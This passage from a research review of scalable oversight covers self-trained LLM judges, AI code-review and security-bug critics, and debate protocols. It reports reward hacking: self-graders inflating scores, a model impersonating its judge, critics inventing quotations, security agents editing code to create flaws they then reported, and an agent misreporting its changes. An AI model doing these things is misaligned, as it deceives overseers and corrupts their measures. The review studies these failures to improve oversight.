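All 12 outside scores improved in the version Liu and colleagues kept, by 0.9 to 3.7 points on the three tests measured in percentages. This is good evidence that a model can learn something general from auditing its own judging. The improvement also helped in practice. The researchers had the trained 9B judge choose between pairs of responses, then trained the 27B model on its choices. The 27B model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 80.9% to 81.5%, while training on the untrained judge's choices lowered it to 79.0%.

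They also trained the 9B judge with other sources of reward or data. The table gives each method's peak and final scores, except for the two methods that imitate stronger models, which have only a final score.

| Training method | Monitored set (%) | CheckEval (correlation) | HealthBench (%) | RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.8 | 0.422 | 82.5 | 76.0 |
| RecurSE | 73.7 / 75.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 |
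| Checker that stays as it was before training | 62.7 / 61.3 | 0.442 / 0.454 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 76.5 / 77.8 |
| Separate 27B model as checker | 73.1 / 72.4 | 0.471 / 0.459 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 79.9 / 79.4 |
| Reward for agreeing with the majority | 65.3 / 56.5 | 0.447 / 0.435 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 73.1 / 73.0 |
| Imitating 6,400 evaluations by stronger models | 64.2 | 0.329 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Imitating about 17,000 such evaluations | 70.2 | 0.394 | 83.5 | 77.1 |

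RecurSE clearly beat the majority reward, a kind of vote among the judge's own evaluations. The majority reward briefly improved the judge's accuracy on the monitored set, then left it lower than before training, much as Rahman and colleagues' majority reward eventually failed. However, RecurSE takes more computation, because its checker has to read and score every evaluation.

The results give weaker support to Liu and colleagues' claim that judge and checker must improve together. The separate 27B checker, which never changed, did about as well as RecurSE on the monitored set and better on RubricBench and CheckEval. RecurSE had a clear advantage on HealthBench, where it led by 6 points. The 27B checker also gave steadier results, with no late collapse on any of these tests.

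RecurSE probably did better than imitation because it gives the judge feedback on its current mistakes. Liu and colleagues think imitation did worse because a fixed set of examples becomes too easy as the judge improves. But RecurSE also trains on fixed responses and criteria, and only the judge's own evaluations change during training.

### Why the gains ran out

After step 130, the 9B judge kept improving on the monitored criteria but got worse on almost everything else. Its accuracy on the full lists of criteria for the same 100 prompts fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. Late in training, the checker gave even mediocre reasoning a 3 or a 4, so the scores varied too little to be of much use for training. It sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score, and its reasoning could run so long that it never reached a score.

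Accuracy on the monitored set alone would have selected step 180. Across the four outside tests, that version averaged 5.4 points below the best available, while the version *V* selected averaged 1.2 points below. On Gemma, both rules selected step 160, so the evidence that *V* is the better guide comes from one training run. Stopping early also mattered less for the other two models, whose scores fell only slightly by the end or, on RubricBench, kept rising.

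It is less certain that the checker's decline caused the damage. Liu and colleagues also tried selecting the version whose checker scores correlated best with the scores the evaluations deserved, and on the 9B model this selected the last step. The checker's scores may therefore have become too high or too low while it could still tell good evaluations from bad ones. The run with the unchanging checker lost 9 points on HealthBench between its peak and the end, so a judge can decline even when its checker stays the same.

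Reinforcement learning can also collapse by itself. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a 7B model trained on competitive programming. Its success rate, which it was being trained to improve, rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. So *V* may be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't identify the cause.

### Other loops that inflate their own scores

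In RecurSE, the checker reads a written evaluation before scoring it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested the incentive to inflate scores without that step. Two small models answered a question and then graded themselves, and in one condition the grade was the reward. On summarisation, Llama 3.1 8B earned a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05. When outside scores were the reward, both reward and accuracy were about 0.20. When the models still graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward, much of the inflation disappeared, though they remained overconfident. Inflation was worst on summarisation, where it is least clear what counts as a good answer.

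Self-assessment can also work well for a long time before it fails. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a 4B Qwen model according to how likely it was to answer "Yes" when asked whether its own solution was correct. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when it was trained with known answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Using a panel of four different models as evaluators did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely did.

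Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern in a 4B Qwen model that had to answer math questions without writing out its reasoning. Self-training raised the share of answers that the model accepted from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to models from other developers. When Zhou required approval from all three judges, each from a different model family, 55% of the wrong answers still passed.

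When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the proposed answer will accept it. Critique chains are meant for problems the judge cannot solve alone, where this procedure is least likely to work.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is risky for a model and its verifier to share weights. A model can get more reward from a separate verifier only by writing responses that the verifier scores higher. A model that verifies itself can also get more by grading more leniently, and ordinary training does not favor one over the other. In the paper's experiment, a model that checked its own responses against a list of requirements fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval, the instruction-following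 test, within 400 steps. With the addition of examples with known labels and a penalty for approving doubtful responses, the score rose to 77.0% instead. Training with a separate 20B verifier raised it to 84.2%.

Whether the judge should learn alongside the model it trains seems to depend on how good its judgments are at the start. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, corrupted some of a model's judgments of its own safety-related answers. When about 85% of the judgments agreed with GPT-5's, training improved the answers. At 81% agreement, it made almost no difference, and at 72% the answers got 13 points worse over three rounds.

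The next experiment compared a judge that kept changing with one that stayed fixed after the same first round. At 72% agreement, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 with the fixed one. In RecurSE, the changing checker did far better than the fixed one on the monitored set. Both results make sense if updating the judge strengthens whatever effect its judgments already have on training, good or bad.

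### Adding a third level

A third critic could audit RecurSE's checker, and its scores could train the checking just as the checker's scores train the judging. No researcher in this group tested this. It would help only if the third critic ranked the checker's audits better than chance, and a copy of the same model would probably share the checker's blind spots. The third critic could also introduce more bias. In the work of Wu, Yuan and colleagues, the judge quickly picked up a preference for high scores from the level above it.

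A longer chain of critics would need few additional human labels. Once people have verified the verdicts on the responses, those labels determine which of the judge's verdicts are right, what score the checker should give each evaluation, and therefore how accurately the third critic assesses the checker. Developers could use the same 250 labelled criteria to find the level at which errors begin to grow, then drop that level or stop training.

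People must still be able to judge the work in the monitored set. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where the check is strongest. Formal proof checkers are the strongest checks, and a model's unaided opinion of itself is the weakest. If people can verify only easier work, the monitored set will reveal a checker's failure on harder work only if the checker starts failing on both at about the same time. RecurSE provides some evidence that this happens, because the 9B checker's accuracy on HealthBench also peaked near step 130. But physicians could label those answers, so the result doesn't test work that people can't judge.

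## Second critics in working systems

People who run working systems seldom have verified labels like those Liu and colleagues used to monitor their judge, but they need second critics because AI reviewers write more complaints than people can check. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Several companies now have AI agents check each reported bug before a developer sees it.

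### Checking bug reports before a developer reads them

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs its AI reviewer on nearly every pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging. Several agents search for bugs in parallel. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against the code's actual behavior, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*. The system ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

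The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The launch post doesn't report how many candidates the verification step discards, how many of those were real bugs, or how accurate either stage is. It also doesn't include the number of findings engineers rated, so they may not have checked some of the unmarked ones.

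OpenAI built a single reviewer instead of adding a second critic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave it access to the whole code base and let it run code, which helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They want it to post a comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the cost to the reader, which they write as

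P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth posting if it is more than 21% likely to be right. If catching the bug saves only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. A filter using this rule will discard many comments that are probably right but unimportant, so the share it discards doesn't measure how many comments were false.

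Trębacz and colleagues take the opposite priority when they train models to write code. Automated checks during training should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less because no developer has to read them.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measures its Bugbot reviewer in a similar way. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports that when Bugbot left beta in July 2025, developers had resolved 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the code, and that this later rose to 78%. A language model decided whether they had resolved each one. An early version of Bugbot examined each change eight times, dropped bugs that only one pass had found, and had a validator model check the rest for false positives, according to a description by Cursor that a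 user quotes in the forum post *Bug bot efficiency*.

Zhao treats the unresolved bugs as false positives, but a developer may postpone a real bug or decide that it doesn't matter. Anthropic's reviewer has a separate label for real bugs that were in the code before the change, and a developer can reasonably fix those later. A developer may also follow a mistaken comment because that is quicker than arguing with it. These rates therefore measure how useful developers found the comments, and only indirectly whether the comments were right.

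### What unfiltered complaints can do

False or trivial complaints do more damage when another AI agent acts on them automatically. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third responded to the review. Imbue took 15 pieces of code that already passed all the tests. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, and six of those issues were requests for more tests. After the third agent responded, one of the 15 no longer passed.

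In one example that Imbue describes, a fix to a colour calculation was correct, and the reviewer asked only for tests. The third agent added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It concluded that its changes had not caused the failure. A second critic that checked whether the reviewer's complaint was true would not have helped, because the tests were missing.

Telling the third agent that it could skip issues it wasn't confident about prevented the worst failures. The agent then had to decide whether a complaint was worth acting on, which is part of a second critic's job. Imbue chose code that was already correct for this test, so review could only lower the measured scores. Across Imbue's wider set of tasks, the average score did not change significantly.

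### Real bugs that the filter discards

Kodus, which sells an AI code reviewer, has published counts of what its second critics removed. *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* describes the company's tests on 136 known bugs from five real code repositories. A finder proposes bugs, and verifiers then try to refute them. In one test, Kodus ran the finder several times and merged the results. In another, several verifiers voted on each finding.

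| Stage | Known bugs found | False findings | Share of findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder, standard setting | 72 | 170 | 30% |
| Finder, several passes merged | 84 | 328 | 20% |
| Another run, before the verifiers voted | 83 | 294 | 22% |
| The same run, after they voted | 52 | 159 | 25% |

The vote discarded 166 findings, of which 135 were false and 31 were real bugs. However, most of the findings the second critics reviewed were false to begin with. Discarding 166 at random would have kept about 46 of the real bugs, typically give or take four. The second critics kept 52, so their judgment was at best slightly better than chance.

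The count of false findings may be too high. Kodus had a model match each finding against the list of known bugs, so a real bug missing from the list could have counted as false. Kodus also found that the number of known bugs the same system caught varied by about six between runs, which is half the gain from running the finder several times.

An earlier version of the verifier discarded any finding it couldn't confirm. In one run it discarded seven serious findings, including a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which two operations finish. Kodus then required the verifier to have a concrete reason to refute a finding before discarding it. In the relevant comparison, this roughly doubled the share of known bugs that reached the developer, but it also let more false findings through. A second critic's usefulness can therefore depend as much on what it does when unsure as on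 how well it judges.

Most of the misses that Kodus could not fix happened before any verifier was involved. In one case, the finder read a line of Ruby code that passed a user-supplied web address to the function `open`. It discussed nearby security risks but didn't recognise that `open` can send a request over the network, which would let an attacker make the server contact addresses the attacker chose. The finder never reported the bug, so the verifiers had nothing to check.

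### Security flaws and the value of a test

Agarwal, working alone over 31 days, used a longer sequence of AI critics to look for flaws in security software and other programs. In the first stage, one agent argued that a reported flaw was real, and two others tried to refute it after seeing only the claim, not the first agent's reasoning. The second stage used two defenders and three attackers. The third stage required an actual test where possible, and in the fourth a model from another company reviewed the remaining flaws.

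The critics rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. On two programs that Agarwal examined after settling the procedure, they rejected 25 of 30. The first stage rejected about 63% of all candidates, and the second about 42% of those left. These rates are only rough, because together they account for nearly all the rejections, yet Agarwal attributes about five to the fourth stage. Agarwal assigned rejections to stages afterwards, and no second person checked them.

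The most serious mistake was a false alarm about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten agents assigned to check a reported flaw all confirmed it. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. The agents wrongly assumed that an altered message that passed the first check would yield the real key. It yields a wrong key, which fails the next check, so the attacker learns nothing. Another agent disproved the flaw by compiling the library and running three test cases. Agarwal made testing mandatory after this.

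The critics also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour management library, because triggering it seemed to need an input of at least 174 megabytes. An agent told to look for easier ways to trigger it found one that needed 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw received a CVE identifier, an entry in the public register of security flaws. Agarwal had to overrule the critics to reopen the case. Nobody measured how many of the other rejected candidates were real.

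Outsiders confirmed some of the remaining reports. Four flaws, including the one in lcms2, received CVE identifiers, and maintainers merged fixes for eight other problems. This is stronger evidence than a developer's reaction to a comment, but it covers only the reports that passed the filter.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains how the internet infrastructure company checks its own code. One group of agents looks for flaws and must say who the attacker would be. Ordinary code checks that the files named in a report exist, and then a separate agent, which cannot report flaws of its own, tries to disprove the claim. A second system, which uses a different model, later reviews the remaining claims and judges whether an attacker could reach each flaw in the running software. By June 2026 the second system held 13,841 findings from 145 code repositories.

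Cloudflare requires a working test that runs on the original code. Without this rule, agents sometimes edited the code so that their attack worked and then reported the flaw they had just created. The drawback is that Cloudflare treats a real flaw as fake if nobody can demonstrate it. Agents can ask for missing tools, such as a particular operating system, and Cloudflare repeats the task once a person provides them. The company gives no rate of missed flaws because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code, but repeated runs keep finding new ones.

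Checking a reported flaw can also take people a lot of time. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models can do in areas such as security, had an agent look for bugs in popular Python libraries and found hundreds of candidates. Three experts reviewed each of the most important ones, for an average of an hour per bug. The team preferred losing real bugs to burdening volunteer maintainers with false ones, so it dropped any bug that one of the three was unsure about, then checked the rest itself.

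### Why these figures don't measure ease

Those who built these systems also measured them, and they counted different errors.

| System | What settled whether a report was right | False alarms counted? | Missed bugs counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code reviewer | Engineers marking posted findings as incorrect | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | People rating its comments on open-source code, and whether programmers changed their code | Yes, on the open-source code | Only among bugs already known |
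| Kodus's code reviewer | A list of 136 known bugs | Yes | Yes, among the listed bugs |
| Agarwal's security reviews | Tests, and acceptance by maintainers or standards bodies | Yes, among survivors | No, though Agarwal recovered one |

None of these systems was set up to show whether judging a critique (C1) is easier than judging the work. For that, researchers would need to give comparable judges both tasks on work with known faults, then compare their accuracy and time. Some of the successes also came from running a test, as with the false alarm about OpenSSL, so they may be due to better evidence rather than an easier question.

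The share of findings that a filter discards is a poor measure of the filter, because it depends on how many false complaints the first critic makes. Cloudflare, for example, deliberately tunes its first agents to over-report. The acceptance rate for the remaining findings also does not show how many real ones the filter discarded. Suppose a first critic reports 200 bugs, 40 of them real. One filter passes 38 real bugs and 2 false ones, and another passes 19 real bugs and 1 false one. Developers would find 95% of the reports correct in both cases, but the first filter lost 2 real bugs and the second lost 21.

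Trębacz and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether reviewing code can take less computation than writing it. They gave OpenAI's reviewer different amounts of computation and counted how many known, confirmed bugs it found again. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious ones. But an earlier AI reviewer had already caught these bugs, so the test leaves out any that are hard for such reviewers to see. As computation fell, the results got worse faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also compares writing code with criticising it, which is one level below comparing a critique (C1) with a critique of it (C2).

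The deployment figures support a more modest claim, that second critics mainly remove false complaints. Agarwal's agents rejected many doubtful reports, leaving few enough for people to handle. It remains unclear whether the same computation would have done more good running another first critic, since Cloudflare found that a single run catches only about half the bugs that several runs find together.

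### A randomised study of peer review

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI system commented privately on peer reviews, which are C1s of the submitted papers, and the reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. The organisers chose at random which reviews the AI would comment on, so the deployment avoids one weakness of the code-review figures.

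The system made five calls to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two wrote comments on the review and a third merged them. A fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, which makes it a third-order critic (C3), and a fifth arranged the remaining comments. Four automatic tests then checked that the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, didn't just repeat the review and had the right format. None tested whether the comments were correct. Thakkar and colleagues don't report how many comments the fourth call removed, or how often it was right to remove them.

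The organisers selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and kept 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received comments, 2,692 didn't need any, and 829 got none because the comments failed the tests twice. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the control group. That comparison leaves out the selected reviews that received no comments. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback raised it by at least 13 points.

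One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of Meta models. The system pointed to a table of Llama 2 results, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Here a C2 corrected a mistaken complaint, but such corrections were rare. Thakkar and colleagues had told the system to point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the paper, so most of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. They also designed it not to suggest new criticisms, so it did not raise flaws that the reviewer had missed.

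The feedback had small effects on the later discussion. Authors' replies to the selected reviews averaged 855 words, compared with 807 in the control group, and reviewers' answers averaged 116 words, compared with 110. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that chance could explain. Longer replies may mean authors had clearer criticisms to answer, but Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether reviews or decisions became more accurate.

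The team asked two AI researchers to compare 100 reviews before and after revision, without telling them which version was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 reviews came from reviewers who had received three or four comments and adopted more than 60% of them. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar's summary for the conference's blog, gives the 89% figure without mentioning this selection. Across the whole study, reviewers adopted only about one comment in six, according to a model that compared the versions. The 89% therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice.

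Length may also have influenced the ratings, since revised reviews were 80 words longer on average. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of length at NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten reviews with repeated headings, summaries and abstracts, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. Raters scored the padded versions about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than other raters scored the originals. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, the team later warned that this bias could distort measurements of how well language models help with peer review, and cited the ICLR study.

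Length probably doesn't explain the whole preference. Even with nearly 500 words of padding, a rating of the longer version was higher than a rating of the original only about 64% of the time, and the ICLR revisions were much shorter and often added real content. But the two studies collected their ratings differently, so the comparison is rough.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that two people rating the same reviews disagreed about their quality 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as NeurIPS reviewers disagree about papers. If critiques were much easier to judge than the work they criticise, people would probably have agreed about them more often, though agreement isn't a direct measure of accuracy.

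## Critique chains compared with debate

Debate is the best-known alternative to a critique chain and has a longer experimental record. Both depend on a judge being able to settle a narrow dispute about work that is too hard to assess as a whole. They differ in what each participant may argue, which affects the mistakes a judge can make and what models learn from training in each protocol.

### One question under both protocols

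Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original? The options are (A) the same, (B) 4% lower, (C) 4% higher, and (D) it depends on the price. The answer is B, because £100 becomes £120 and then £96.

In the chain that Wen and colleagues designed, two people answer first. One picks A because the changes seem to cancel out, and the other picks D because 20% of a high price is a large sum. Two critics then read both answers. One sides with A, and the other rejects both and answers B, because the cut is 20% of £120, which is £24. The person writing the critique of the critiques (C2) reads all four texts, checks that multiplication and answers B.

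In a debate, an experimenter might assign answer B to Alice and answer A to Bob. Bob argues that two equal changes cancel out. Alice replies that the second change applies to £120, so the cut is £24. Bob then has to dispute the £24, which the judge can check. If the experimenter had assigned A and D instead, the judge would have had no right answer to choose.

| | Critique chain | Debate with assigned sides | Proposer-critic debate |
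|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Two answerers, two critics, then a second critic | Two debaters, over several turns | A proposer, then a critic, sometimes the proposer again |
| Who picks the side | Each author | The experimenter | The proposer picks an answer, and the critic attacks it or, in some versions, may agree |
| What a turn may answer | The whole question, with an answer nobody has given yet | The opponent's case, in support of a fixed answer | The solution, or the critique of it |
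| What the judge sees | All the texts, if the judge writes the top critique | The question and the transcript, sometimes without the source text | The question, the solution, the critique and any rebuttal |
| When it stops | At a level fixed in advance | After a set number of turns, or when neither side can add anything that would change the verdict | After the critique or the rebuttal |

Wen and colleagues contrast their protocol with debate, which is zero-sum. A debate can also narrow a disputed point until it is small enough to check, whereas each level of their chain considers the whole question again.

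*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The programmer traces the function and defends the result. The reviewer then disputes one step, a library call, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

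Debates don't always narrow in this way. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described debates that the judge evaluated as a single transcript, without a tree of subclaims or one decisive point. The company expected this process to be less brittle, but to need extremely large amounts of resources to settle some questions.

Both first answers to the price question were wrong, so the second critic could correct them only because it was free to give a new one. But that freedom helps only if the second critic can do the sum. When nobody at the top of the chain can solve the problem, a new answer is worth little, and the narrowing that debate offers becomes more valuable.

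### Whether debate helps judges

Most debate experiments measure how often a judge picks the right answer. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), they usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues unopposed for a randomly assigned answer.

The early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were people, but debates between GPT-4 models did not help. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. *Training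 Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters against themselves, and the judge saw only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal.

When judges can't read the passage, debate helps partly by showing them evidence from it, and its advantage shrank when they could read the passage themselves. The consultancy baseline was also sometimes weak. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this early work, describes an AI judge that believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. The 2024 self-play study trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that only debate made judges significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

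Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges that were less capable than the debaters on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. They compared debate with consultancy and with a judge who answered alone. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat answering alone. A judge in a critique chain also sees everything the critics see, so the hidden-text results are weak evidence about which protocol is better.

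Recent studies with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many hold strong beliefs, were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Model judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 participants. In the basic version, each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate about them and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

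Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the number of right answers rose from 38 to 53 with debate and fell from 41 to 39 with consultancy. Debate clearly improved people's answers, but the debate group started lower and so had more mistakes to correct. The two groups also ended only 9 points apart, which could be due to chance, and the debate group's final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

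Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But they report a p-value of 1.0 for that rise, so it is not evidence of an effect.

Model judges benefited less reliably from debate. When not instructed to hold a particular belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

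*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiment, a proposer wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

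Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the other two pairs. The clearest case is the judge gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, which did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, depending on the format. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge mostly summarised the critique instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the same habit would do harm in a critique chain, where each level encourages the reader to rely on the one below.

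Some researchers have models argue only for their own answers instead of assigning them positions. In Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, two expert models defended their conflicting answers, and a weaker third model judged between them without seeing the question's other evidence. This consistently beat a single expert across six tasks, some multilingual and some involving images. But a single expert is a weak baseline, because the second expert adds work as well as disagreement.

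### When the speakers may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested how much it matters that debaters with assigned sides cannot concede.

The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two expert models had given different answers, one of them right. In a debate, each expert defended its first answer for up to five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the experts looked for the point that their disagreement depended on, and after each exchange each one either kept its answer or switched to the other's. A much weaker model then gave the verdict. The table shows averages across two pairs of experts, two judges and three sets of questions.

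| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Judge, after a debate | 49.2 |
| Judge, after reading two experts who argued separately | 57.0 |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| The answer of the more accurate expert in each pair, with no judge | 64.6 |

One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that, and it did worse than showing the judge two arguments written independently.

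The advantage of disagreement resolution is weak evidence about the judge, because the score mostly measures how well the experts resolved their disagreements. The experts ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and when Jiang and colleagues checked one judge, it had accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. With a stronger judge, debate scored about 3 points higher than disagreement resolution.

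Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. If dishonest experts agree on an answer, the judge has no dispute to examine. A critique chain has the same weakness when both C1s support the same wrong answer.

### What each protocol teaches a model

So far this comparison has covered models that argue without being trained on the verdicts. When developers do train models on the verdicts, each protocol rewards some behavior, which may not be what the models were instructed to do.

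*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. The judge here was a smaller model, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of favorable votes, *r*. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, which read the solution, argued against it and earned 1 − *r*.

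Without a critic, the model learned to trick the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated it. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed close to that peak. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

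One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for defeating them. Late in training it rarely conceded, and it quibbled over the wording of problems as much as a critic told to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them.

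Critique chains would create different incentives from debate, depending on what the developers reward. If they reward a C1 whenever the C2 endorses its answer, both critics can earn full reward by agreeing on a wrong answer. In the work on step-by-step mathematical marking, rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer produced this kind of collapse. Debate prevents this because a critic that agrees with a wrong solution gives up its own reward, but it also rewards critics for attacking correct solutions.

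Developers could instead reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favors. Critics have this job in a critique chain. Kenton and colleagues tried this using known answers, and the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. The critic could tell which solutions were wrong but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from.

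### When hostile critics become debaters

A critique chain becomes a debate when each author has a fixed side and gains what the other side loses. The output, C1 and C2 are then a solution, an attack on it, and a defence of it. If every critic attacks the text it reviews but may still choose any answer, the chain is a series of harsh reviews rather than a debate.

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues was not adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer and both could win. In the comments on their post *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader called the set-up "a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

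In a debate, a rebuttal is a critique of a critique (C2) written by the side whose work was criticized. Several debate studies compare a critique alone with a critique followed by a rebuttal on the same tasks, so they show what the second critique adds.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added no measurable benefit. For the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of solutions. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A critique helped this judge, and a rebuttal helped further. A model trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a single critique.

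Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a third comparison, on 28 questions in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles. The researchers imitated the pressure of training, without training a model, by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge rated most highly. When the judge worked without a critique, this selection lowered accuracy on coding and proof questions even as the judge's ratings rose. Adding a critique restored most of the lost accuracy. Adding a rebuttal then raised accuracy on coding and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

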